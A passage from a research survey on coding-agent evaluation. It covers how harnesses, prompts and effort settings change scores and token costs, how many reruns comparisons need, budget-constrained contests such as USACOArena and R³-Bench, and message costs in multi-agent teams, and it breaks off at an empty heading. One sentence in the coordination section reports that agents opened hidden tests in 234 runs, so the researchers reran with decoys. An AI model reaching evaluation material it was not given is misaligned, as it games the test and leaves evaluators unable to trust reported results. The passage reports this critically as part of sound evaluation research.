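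The clearest exception in Liu and Han's data is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses on the 447 tasks. OpenCode limits a single response to 32,000 tokens and doesn't ask the model to continue if it reaches the limit. Thirty-four attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue and lost only one attempt to the limit. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, its passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This is consistent with the limit lowering OpenCode's score, though the gain fell just short of statistical significance.

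The same harness did unusually well with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks over two runs, but by less than two points on the other 447 tasks. Turning off reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and made no detectable difference in the other two harnesses. Fan and colleagues had already seen in SWE-Effi that a harness can suit one model and not another, though they had no reruns to compare against.

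In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks and found one such misfit. A model called Inkling scored 91.6% in OpenCode and 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent but only 84.1% in Pi, while the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each stayed within two points across the harnesses. Over all nine combinations, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%. The remaining 65% was variation from attempt to attempt. That figure probably overstates the role of pure chance because, with only one counted attempt per task, it also includes any advantage that a particular combination has on a particular task.

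Average scores can also hide opposite effects on different kinds of work. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) used 80 private tasks to compare the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own models with deepagents, a neutral harness that works with any model. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness scored 48.8% overall and deepagents scored 50.0%. Anthropic's harness was nine points behind on repository tasks but 24 points ahead on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the finding needs a fresh test.

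### Why the reported cost gaps range from 3% to 139-fold

Arjmandi's cost figures are among the few that anyone has compared with real bills. Per solved task, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as Anthropic's with Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. The estimates for OpenAI were within 2% to 4% of actual spending. For Anthropic, 25% to 29% of the spending was unexplained, probably because 58 runs ended without reporting their usage. Depending on how that spending was split between the two harnesses, the Opus ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so it's unclear which harness was cheaper with Opus. An earlier version of the paper put the two ratios at 2.6 and 1.8, partly because it counted cached tokens twice. The difference in time is less doubtful. Completed runs took about 50% longer in the neutral harness with both models.

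Other studies report much larger gaps:

| Study | Tasks | Cost gap between harnesses | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | 45 hard, 445 other | 1.03 to 4 times | list price per attempt |
| Arjmandi | 80 | 1.2 to 1.6 times | list price per solved task |
| Dan and colleagues | 642 | 1.1 times (GLM-5.3), 2 times (Kimi K3) | tokens per solved task |
| Weinberger and Hozez | 24 small ones | 5 to 30 times | cost per solved task |
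| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | 1 | 23 times | list price per run |
| Vats and Golev | 50 | 40 times | tokens per solved task |
| *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* | 1 | 139 times | tokens |

The 40-fold gap comes from *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026). Vats and Golev ran two models once each in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by at most eight points. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose harness used 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million, although both took around 20 turns per task.

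That figure for Goose is hard to believe because it works out at about 750 tokens per turn. Even mini-SWE-agent, which has a tiny preamble, sends about 1,400 tokens on its first call, before there is any history. Goose's total probably leaves out most of the text it resends. Vats and Golev took that total from a single field with no breakdown. They mention token accounting as one possible cause of the gap but still call the 40-fold ratio robust. OpenCode and OpenHands, the two harnesses whose tokens they counted in the same way, differed by a factor of only 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other. These ratios are in line with what Liu and Han, Arjmandi, and Dan and colleagues found.

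Caching explains another of the large gaps. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. On one provider's servers, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 through Pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, mostly because the provider served much less of Claude Code's input from its cache. Such a gap depends on the combination of harness and provider, and could disappear with a different provider. Caching can also make cost depend on the order of the runs, since a later run may reuse text whose storage was billed to an earlier one. For this reason, *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) does not report billed cost.

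Short tasks exaggerate the effect of a long preamble. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) found that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as Pi on small tasks involving fewer than four files each. Claude Code sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text with each call and took two to seven times as many turns. Liu and Han's measurements imply that, with GLM-5.3-Flash, a ten-step session would need about five times as much input in Claude Code as in mini-SWE-agent. The ratio was 1.8 in the real sessions of 80 to 90 steps, where history makes up most of the input.

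The most extreme figure, a 139-fold gap between the best and worst harness for one model, has the weakest evidence. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) ran each combination only once in its main comparison, on a single task. One run that keeps repeating the same steps is enough to produce a ratio that large.

Harnesses also change quickly. Liu and Han put Claude Code's preamble at 16,600 tokens, while *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports 12,800 in a slightly later release, though different methods may explain part of the gap. Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, where it passed 34 of the hard tasks, and in the current one, where it passed 35 or 36. The old release, which didn't turn on extended reasoning by default, cost 44% as much to run. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), who tested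 35 consecutive releases of one harness with a fixed model and found that token use nearly doubled with no significant gain in score.

### What a sentence in the prompt or an effort setting can cost

The user's instructions also affect cost. Weinberger and Hozez wrote 18 versions of the prompt for each of their 24 tasks and tested them on six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5. Asking the agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one multiplied the open-weight models' reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4. Success didn't improve; it was 95.2% with this instruction and 96.5% without it. The agent typically worked out about three more solutions in its reasoning and then discarded them. Asking it to think deeply multiplied reasoning by 1.6 to 2.2. Repeating the task word for word added almost nothing to the cost, so the extra cost came from the work the prompt requested,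 not its length.

Success rates above 95% left little room for improvement, and hardly any of the tasks involved a choice between designs, where comparing approaches might help. Asking an agent to economize can also make results worse. Weinberger and Hozez found that a prompt that limited the scope and set a clear stopping point did no harm on well-specified tasks. On an ambiguous task, it led the agent to skip a file of requirements, and three of five attempts failed, compared with none under the ordinary prompt.

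Most current models also have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason. Weinberger and Hozez built a controller to lower the effort where less would suffice, and tested it with Claude Sonnet 5 on the same five tasks in two harnesses. It reduced the cost by about 19% in Claude Code and by 75% in DeepSeek's harness, from 28 to 7 cents per run. The saving was larger in DeepSeek's harness because its default setting is intensive reasoning. All the attempts in that harness succeeded, so the tasks were too easy to show whether lower effort would cause more failures.

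Reducing a model's reasoning may greatly lower the number of harder tasks it solves. When Liu and Han turned off HY4-Preview's reasoning in Claude Code, the cost of a hard task fell from 2.86 to 2.14 yuan, and the number solved fell from 23 to 18. At face value, that saves less than one dollar for each lost solution. The drop between single runs could be chance, but scores also fell when Li and colleagues lowered effort on SWE-bench.

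Cost per task therefore depends on the model, the harness and the settings together, and a comparison that omits any of them can mislead. *Skill Roulette* (2026), which measures how often agents use the skill files they are given, recorded the default effort settings on October 10, 2026. Claude Code ran Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort, and OpenAI's Codex ran GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort. A comparison of the two products at their default settings would also have been a comparison of two effort levels.

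### How many tasks and reruns a comparison needs

Two runs on Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks give different results on about six of them, the fewest that can produce a significant result in McNemar's test. A true difference of 13 points would therefore be significant only about half the time. At this rate of disagreement, at least 55 tasks are needed for an 80% chance of detecting even the largest possible difference. With about 445 tasks, a single run of each harness has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points.

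For smaller differences, evaluators need repeated runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a standard approximation for the number of runs of each system that gives an 80% chance of detection:

$$\text{runs per system} \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{g^2}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the score across identical runs and *g* is the gap to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of around 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. At that level, detecting a two-point gap takes 9 runs of each system, and detecting a one-point gap takes 36. At 50 cents per attempt, comparing two systems on 500 tasks would cost $4,500 for a two-point gap and $18,000 for a one-point gap. A two-point improvement is worth $1 per task to a team that values a solution at $50, so if the test led the team to a better system, the team would have to use it on 4,500 tasks to recover the $4,500.

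A single run can be misleading even on a large set of tasks. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 447 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Anyone with only that run would have reported it as an effect of the harness. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

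Repeating a run only establishes which system is better on the tasks tested, so it doesn't make up for having too few of them. OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash appeared in both runs on the 45 hard tasks but nearly disappeared on the others. A team choosing a system for one recurring job needs to test only that job, but has to repeat it many times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times on the flight-delay task. They estimate that telling two agents apart on the same GLM model would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. With three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

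Large cost gaps are much easier to establish. Two runs on the 45 hard tasks were enough to show that GLM-5.3-Flash costs more per solution in Claude Code (95% interval 3.0 to 6.4 yuan) than in OpenCode (0.9 to 2.2 yuan). Smaller gaps need more data. HY4-Preview cost 2.41 yuan per attempt in its first OpenCode run and 1.63 yuan in its second, with nothing changed, so a cost ratio of 1.3 from one run of 45 tasks is weak evidence of a real difference.

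A token limit can turn a difference in token use into a difference in score. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses passed about 83% of the tasks. When Liu and Han counted every attempt that had written more than 7,900 tokens as a failure, Claude Code's pass rate fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. The agents had worked without knowing about any limit, so these figures reflect how much each one normally writes and don't show how well it would have done had it known the limit.

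## Contests in which agents must pay for their decisions

To test how an agent works when it knows its budget, an experimenter has to announce the budget at the start and deduct from it for each action. Zhou and colleagues did this in USACOArena, and several groups have since tested newer models in similar ways.

### The rules of USACOArena

Each contest has 12 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a programming competition for high-school students. Three problems come from each of four levels, and each problem is worth 1 point at Bronze, 2 at Silver, 5 at Gold and 10 at Platinum, so a perfect score is 54. A solution earns points only if it passes every hidden test.

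Each agent starts with 20 million credits. On every turn the server sends it the current scores and its own spending, and the agent chooses whether to read a problem, buy a hint, test code, submit a solution or quit. The charges are as follows:

| Item | Credits |
|---|---|
| Tokens | in proportion to the model's price |
| Testing code | 10 per request |
| Hint | 500 to 1,500 |
| Elapsed time | *α* per unit of time |
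| Wrong submission | 100, counted only in tie-breaks |

The cheapest hint is general advice on contest strategy. The most expensive ones include a similar problem with a full solution. The organiser sets *α*, the price of time. An agent can continue as long as

$$C_{\text{action}} + \alpha T \le 20{,}000{,}000$$

where *C*_action is what it has spent on tokens, hints and tests, and *T* is the time since it started. Points decide the ranking. If two agents tie, the one with the lower total of credits and penalties ranks higher.

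Suppose an agent with 3 million credits left has failed several times on a Gold problem and hasn't yet opened one of the Silver problems. Another attempt at the Gold problem costs 200,000 credits, about what Gemini 2.5 Pro spent per call on problems it couldn't solve. If the attempt has a 5% chance of success, it is worth an expected 0.25 points, or 1.25 points per million credits. If the Silver problem would take a million credits and has a 70% chance of success, it is worth an expected 1.4 points per million, so the agent should move on.

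Buying a hint could change that. If a 1,500-credit hint doubled the chance of solving the Gold problem to 10%, the next attempt would be worth about 2.5 points per million credits, and the agent should buy the hint and stay on the problem. At these prices, raising the chance of success from 5% to 5.04% is enough to justify buying the hint. The calculation is easy, but the agent has to estimate the chances itself.

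### How the 2025 models played

Zhou and colleagues entered eight models in the four contests of the 2024–2025 season and ran each contest five times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.0 points and spent 13.8 million credits. GPT-5-Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 for programming, averaged 9.4 points and spent 4.7 million credits. No other model averaged more than 2.4 points. GPT-5-Codex's best score was 29 points, compared with 19 for Gemini, but Gemini usually finished ahead.

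The two leaders worked very differently. Gemini attempted many problems and, judging by its penalties, made about 41 wrong submissions per contest. GPT-5-Codex made about three wrong submissions per contest and left three quarters of its budget unspent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Gemini won because it competed more effectively, even though GPT-5-Codex could solve harder problems.

Under the contest's rules, GPT-5-Codex was too cautious, because unspent credits matter only in a tie. A buyer who had to pay for the credits might prefer it, because it earned about 2 points per million credits, compared with 1 for Gemini. Gemini's additional points cost about 2 million credits each.

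The ranking also depended on which models entered. In separate matches on the US Open, the season's hardest contest, the ordinary GPT-5 averaged 20.3 points and GPT-5-Codex 8.0. Gemini had averaged 14.6 on the same problems. Only 13% of GPT-5's submissions were correct, compared with 68% of GPT-5-Codex's, but wrong submissions carried almost no penalty.

When two copies of Gemini played each other in nine matches, they rarely tied, and the copy that spent more didn't reliably score more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the first problem matters a lot because a copy that solves it goes on to take sensible risks, while one that can't solve it uses up its budget and then becomes too cautious. They illustrate this with a detailed account of one match, which isn't enough to separate the effect from ordinary variation between identical runs.

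### Would the same budget have bought more points?

Some of the USACOArena data allow a rough test of whether an agent managed its budget badly. Zhou and colleagues measured each problem's difficulty by running Gemini on it separately, with about 10 million credits. The table adds up those results for each contest. The last two columns show what Gemini would have scored on the same runs if it had stopped work on each problem at a fixed limit.

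| Contest | Points for all problems solved alone | Credits spent on them | Points with an equal split (1.67 million each) | Points with easiest first, at most 3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 34 | 14.1 million | 25 | 29 |
| January 2025 | 29 | 8.1 million | 19 | 29 |
| February 2025 | 17 | 4.9 million | 12 | 17 |
| US Open 2025 | 17 | 15.2 million | 8 | 15 |
| Average | 24.3 | | 16.0 | 22.5 |

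In every contest, all the problems that Gemini solved alone would have fitted within the 20 million credits. Yet it averaged 14.0 points in the real contests and never scored more than 19. Reaching the scores in the first column of points requires knowing in advance which problems to skip. The last column doesn't require this, but its limit of 3 million credits was chosen with hindsight, though 4 million gives the same average and 2 million gives 17.3.

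These figures come from one run per problem. An agent in a contest may also have to keep the history of earlier problems in its context, which makes each call more expensive. The two-point gap between 14.0 and 16.0 could easily be luck. A gap of eight or ten points is harder to dismiss, and it is better evidence of bad management than the contest ranking is.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the budget, using the February contest and three runs per setting. Gemini scored 13.2 with the normal budget, 8.3 with half of it and 13.0 with double. They infer that ability limits today's best agents more than budget does. But February is a poor test of this, because even with 10 million credits for each problem, Gemini solved only 17 points' worth. The December and January contests left much more room for gains.

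### Weak points in the design

GPT-5-Codex scored 12.0 in the main February runs, but 4.3 with either half or double the budget. It scored between 3.7 and 5.7 in all six variants that changed only the budget or the price of tests or hints. Free hints and expensive hints both gave 3.7, so prices can't have caused the drop. The paper gives no reason for it. The five main runs may have been lucky, since a single score of 29 adds nearly six points to a five-run average, or something else may have changed between the experiments. Gemini stayed ahead throughout, but its lead over GPT-5-Codex grew from about one point to between four and nine.

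Almost nothing except tokens had a meaningful price. Hints and penalties together made up about 0.05% of Gemini's spending, and a thousand tests would have cost less than a tenth of a typical call. The leaders failed to buy hints when they were stuck, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a lack of self-awareness, but the hints may not have been very useful. Qwen3-235B spent 560,000 credits per contest on hints, enough to buy at least 370, and averaged 1.6 points. Making hints free didn't raise Gemini's score either.

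The instructions also discouraged saving by telling agents that solving problems was "much more important than minimizing the consumed credit". An agent that spent heavily on a slim chance of solving a problem was following those instructions. The contest can therefore show whether an agent divides its budget well between problems, but not whether it can identify problems that aren't worth the money.

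Zhou and colleagues did not charge agents for time in the main comparison. They set *α* to zero because the models ran on different companies' servers, and network delays would have made the charge unfair. The precaution is reasonable, but it removes one of the costs that they criticize other benchmarks for ignoring.

Time limits can reverse a ranking. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific code, recorded when each agent finished its tasks during one-hour sessions. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes and finished ahead, by 67.1% to 63.1%, but it cost $7.90 per task against Astra's $3.56. Fable therefore used about $109 and three hours of machine time more than Astra for each additional task it solved. The agents weren't given a ten-minute deadline, and Fable might have worked faster with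 one.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found a similar effect in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. When agents had up to 32 times the original time limit, most of the gap between harnesses disappeared, so the slower harness mainly needed more time. A contest with a single budget can't show this. Running it at several budgets and several values of *α* would show where the ranking changes.

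### Three teams with different instructions

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues measured delivery time by running three teams of Codex agents. The "Speedy Spendthrift" used as many parallel workers as possible and ignored the cost. The "Frugal Perfectionist" worked cautiously and in sequence, and the "Cost-Aware Strategist" switched between the two approaches according to its remaining budget.

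The fast team scored 3 points, partly because messages between its agents used up much of the budget. The sequential team scored 8 but took 300 minutes. The adaptive team also scored 8 but took far less time.

The fast team followed an instruction to disregard cost, so its result shows that a team can waste its budget on coordination, but not that teams usually do. Zhou and colleagues report one score per team and give no measure of how much it varied. They also don't say how many credits a minute cost, so readers can't tell how much the delay worsened the sequential team's result. If time cost nothing, the sequential team would differ from the adaptive team only in token use.

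### Are contest problems like engineering?

Zhou and colleagues chose contest problems because tasks from real codebases often have missing documentation and vague requirements, which make it hard to isolate an agent's decisions about spending. They took their rules from the ICPC, a contest for university teams. They argue that it resembles engineering because competitors must solve many varied problems quickly using standard methods, and code that fails a single test earns nothing.

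USACOArena differs most from real software development in leaving out the cost of a developer's time. The judge reports immediately whether a solution is correct, and a wrong submission costs at most 100 credits. When Gemini worked on the problems separately, it solved one Silver problem on its 27th submission. If an engineer had to review each attempt at a cost of $5, those 27 reviews would cost $135. An agent that keeps guessing until it gets a correct answer is therefore much more attractive in USACOArena than on a team where people check the code.

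The problems are also independent, and their values are posted in advance. An engineer usually doesn't know what a fix is worth, can't always skip a difficult one, and may have to live with a poor solution for years. Much of an agent's cost on real projects comes from reading a large codebase, which contest problems don't have. USACOArena is a useful test of dividing a budget between separate jobs, which teams with a queue of issues need to do, but its scores are weak evidence of the cost of engineering work in general.

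### Programs that bid for delivery jobs

A program can pass its tests and still make poor decisions when it runs. Danassis and Goel (2025) tested this in *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* with a tournament in which each program manages a delivery company. Companies bid for one parcel at a time, and the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid what it bid. After the auction, each company plans routes for its two vehicles, and the company with the higher profit wins the match.

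Bidding well requires planning ahead. If a van is already driving from Bern to Zurich, a second parcel on that route costs almost nothing to carry, so the company can bid low and still make a profit. A company may even accept a loss on an early job if it expects later ones along the same road. The number of later jobs is unknown, and the programs have limited time to calculate each bid.

Four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1) wrote 40 of the 57 programs, with five methods of prompting. People wrote the other 17 before ChatGPT was released. Graduate students who had taken a course at EPFL, a Swiss university, in 2020 wrote 12 of these, and members of a laboratory there wrote the other five as simple baselines. Every program played every other in 12 tournaments on simplified maps of four countries, for 38,304 matches in total.

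Student programs took the top five places. The best model-written program, by GPT-5, came sixth and won 85% of its matches, compared with 97% for the winner. Thirty-three of the 40 model-written programs ranked below a baseline that estimates the average cost of ten random jobs and bids that amount every time. Danassis and Goel asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the winning program. The new version came tenth and won 90 of its 112 matches per tournament, compared with 108 for the original.

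The models made few syntax errors, but their code often exceeded the time limits, overloaded vehicles or failed to deliver parcels it had won. Danassis and Goel had the models fix every bug that testing revealed and discarded programs they couldn't repair, so the 40 programs that competed were free of these faults. The low rankings therefore reflect poor bidding and planning. A test that checks only whether every parcel arrives would miss these weaknesses, because a company can deliver every parcel at a loss.

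The comparison with people is less clear than the top five places suggest. The students had two to three weeks, and Danassis and Goel picked 12 programs that had done well in the course. Even so, three of the 12 won fewer than half their matches. Results also varied widely within a single model. Of two GPT-5 programs written with the same prompting method, one won 75% of its matches and the other 22%, so writing several programs and playing them against each other to choose the best would have helped a lot. The 2025 models in this study did not run such practice matches, but a current coding agent could.

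The tournament did not limit what the models spent while writing the code, so its results aren't evidence of how agents manage their own budgets. They do support the complaint that pass/fail tests don't measure the quality of a program's decisions.

### Newer models with one budget for several problems

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a closer successor to USACOArena, with newer models and a built-in check on how well each one could have done. Each contest has six problems in programming, mathematics or abstract reasoning. Each model first ran without a limit, then with 20% or 80% of the amount it had used. In the version with tools, the budget is a number of actions, such as running code, and the agent can see how many it has left.

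They also ran each model on every problem alone, at several budget levels and five times per level. If *p*_i(*b*) is the share of runs that solved problem *i* with budget *b*, the reference score for a contest with total budget *B* is

$$\max_{b_1,\dots,b_6}\ \sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i(b_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{6} b_i \le B$$

This is the number of problems the same model could expect to solve with the best division of the budget. The results for programming contests with tools were as follows:

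| Model | Solved with 20% budget | Reference | Solved with 80% budget | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |

Every model fell short of its reference, but the reference is too high. It is calculated with hindsight, and with only five runs per level, some of the measured success rates are too high by luck. The division of the budget that looks best will tend to rely on those inflated rates. GPT-5.5's shortfall of 0.08 with the small budget is therefore not evidence of bad management, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's shortfall of 2.3 problems out of six is too large to be explained by an inflated reference.

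The most convincing evidence that spending decisions affect scores comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues required three of the models to take one paid step on every problem before taking a second on any. With the same 20% budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92 and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. The rule had mixed effects in mathematics and abstract reasoning, where a quick first step reveals less about which problems deserve more effort. The test didn't include GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8.

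The mistakes depended on the size of the budget. With the small budget, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly missed solvable problems because they had used their actions on other problems. With the large budget, GPT-5.5 more often abandoned a problem after making some progress. General ability didn't predict which models would divide a budget well.

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto et al., 2026) sets a task closer to an engineering decision. An agent has to classify or extract information from millions of records, such as product listings, using at most 5 million tokens and ten hours. Asking the model about each record would far exceed the token budget, so the agent has to build something that uses fewer tokens, such as a small trained model or a set of rules. It can check its remaining tokens and time at any point.

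Some of the savings were large. On a task that involved judging whether products matched a shopper's search, Claude Opus 5 built a system that scored 0.499 for $26. Asking Opus 5 about every record would have scored about 0.609 and cost an estimated $17,273. But in 31 of 60 runs, agents did worse than the better of two fixed scripts that used the same number of tokens. The scripts had a cheap model label as many records as the budget allowed, then trained a small model on the labels. On one task, GPT 5.6 Sol averaged exactly 0.500, the score for submitting nothing.

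The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the scripts used labels from GLM 5.3 Flash, while each agent could query only its own model. Still, half of the runs would have done better with a standard recipe than with the agent's own plan. Some agents in this test used much newer models than those in USACOArena, so the problem hasn't disappeared as models have improved.

### Whether agents know and use their budgets

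An agent can't budget well if it misjudges how much a task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) replayed recorded runs and asked the model at each step to give a range for how much more budget it would need, or to declare the task impossible. On successful SWE-bench runs, the true figure fell within the range 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across four kinds of task, all five models tested guessed too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, ending a run when the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs.

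Agents may also ignore the size of the budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave models research questions and a price list of tools. On 115 questions that required an expensive research tool, GPT-5.4 never bought it when the budget was too small, bought it once when the budget was large enough, and bought it three times when the budget was larger still. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake on questions that a cheap search could answer. As its budget grew, its use of the expensive tool rose from 1.4% to 19.4% of questions. Each task was run only once, and question answering is only indirect evidence about coding.

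Only one of these experiments separates the effect of having a limit from the effect of knowing about it. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repair 136 faulty functions, four times under each condition. The limit allowed about two attempts. Some agents were told about it, some weren't, and some got an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead.

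| Condition | Repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Cap, nothing said | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Stating the budget raised the repair rate by 4.4 points over saying nothing, but an irrelevant sentence raised it by 7.2, so the gain isn't evidence that the budget information itself helped. Compared with the irrelevant sentence, stating the budget changed the rate by −2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +0.7. A running count of the remaining tokens didn't help either. A stronger model with more room to plan might use the information better, since two attempts at a single function leave few decisions to make.

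The silent cap saved 9,458 tokens per run but lost 20 repairs per hundred runs, so it saved about 47,000 tokens for each repair lost. Even at $20 per million, the price of Opus 5.5's output, those tokens would cost less than a dollar. Nabi and colleagues emphasise that the cap cut the tokens per repaired function roughly twelvefold, from 13,720 to 1,179, but that ratio makes the cap look much more worthwhile than it is.

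## What it costs agents to coordinate with each other

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One of his reasons was communication. If every worker has to coordinate with every other, the number of channels between *n* workers is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

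Four workers have 6 channels, eight have 28 and sixteen have 120. Suppose a job takes 80 hours of work that divides evenly, and each worker also spends an hour coordinating with each of the others. A team of *n* then needs 80/*n* + (*n* − 1) hours:

| Workers | Channels | Hours until finished | Hours of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 6 | 23 | 92 |
| 9 | 36 | 16.9 | 152 |
| 16 | 120 | 20 | 320 |

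Nine workers finish soonest, and a larger team takes longer. The labour bill rises with every worker added. Going from four workers to nine saves about six hours but uses 60 more hours of labour, which makes sense only if an hour of delay costs about ten times an hour's wage.

Coding agents use tokens to coordinate. In USACOArena, messages between agents used up much of the fast team's budget, but that was one result from a team told to ignore cost. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested Brooks's argument more directly in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, where teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, so the researchers treat eight as the efficient size.

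Tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency, however. If two agents together use as many tokens as one agent would on the same job, the figure halves even though the total is unchanged. Total tokens rose with team size, so a single agent used the fewest. A larger team might still have been worthwhile if it finished sooner or built better applications, but this test measured only tokens. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a token total can't separate the tokens used for coordination from those used for the work itself.

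### How messages grow with the team

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) counted the messages sent in 1,902 runs in which up to 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in Claude Code, wrote small Python programs together. In the "distributed" task, each agent had part of a specification and the team had to piece the whole together. In the "chained" task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a processing pipeline and had to agree with its neighbours on what they passed along.

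The number of messages grew with team size much as Brooks's formula would suggest. On the distributed task, teams of two, four and eight agents sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages per run. On the chained task, messages grew nearly with the square of team size (*n* to the power 1.92). But much of this growth came from an early round of introductions. Agents sent about three messages per sender-recipient pair in teams of two, but only 1.27 in teams of eight. Most pairs that ever communicated did so early in the run, and agents then kept messaging a smaller set of partners.

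To test whether the growth continued, Destefanis and Aste used a 16-step chain, which gave every agent enough work even in the largest team. Teams averaged 21.4 messages per run with four agents, 47.0 with eight and 46.8 with sixteen. The largest teams had switched to broadcasts, which go to everyone at once. Between eight and sixteen agents, direct messages fell from 34.6 to 12.2 and broadcasts rose from 12.3 to 34.0.

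Destefanis and Aste conclude that the messaging cost of adding agents falls to zero at this size. That is true of the number of messages sent, but a broadcast to a team of sixteen has fifteen recipients. If all recipients read every broadcast, the agents read about 121 messages per run in a team of eight and 522 in a team of sixteen, a 4.3-fold increase that matches the increase in the number of channels. Reading a message is cheaper than writing one, and messages got shorter as teams grew, but the quadratic cost may have moved from writing to reading instead of disappearing.

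The distributed task has only four parts, so in a team of eight, four agents had no part of the specification. Those four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

Requiring agents to coordinate through shared files, which one agent writes and many can read, cut output tokens by about 42% for eight agents on the distributed task. On the chained task, where agents already passed their work along in files, the same rule increased output tokens by 10%. With sixteen agents on the long chain, the rule raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, and every run succeeded with or without it.

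### What appointing a leader did

A team might avoid much of this traffic if one agent directed the others. Destefanis and Aste told one agent in its prompt that it was the coordinator, but this did not concentrate messages around that agent or reliably improve success.

Agents opened the hidden tests in 234 runs of the main experiment, which makes its success rates somewhat suspect. Destefanis and Aste therefore repeated the comparison with decoys in place of the tests, using teams of eight in which two agents had conflicting rules. Teams succeeded in 69 of 91 runs without a coordinator and in 69 of 93 runs with one.

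This experiment tested only the effect of a job title, since every agent could still message every other. Wu and colleagues built a real hub, in which a coordinator assigns the work, passes on results and combines them. On five web applications, the hub delivered 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code working alone. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the hub took 34% longer. Nearly all the extra time came from one of the five applications, so the result is weak evidence of how much a hub usually slows the work.

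Dividing the work differently can matter more than appointing a leader. In another test, Destefanis and Aste gave teams an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and of four succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. The tax agent had instructions to pass on unrounded figures, and the formatting agent had instructions to round once at the end. In smaller teams, one agent had both steps and could see how they fitted together. The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run and still got it wrong. They also sent more messages than the teams of four, so counting messages would have shown a higher cost but not why they failed.

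### Two agents in one codebase

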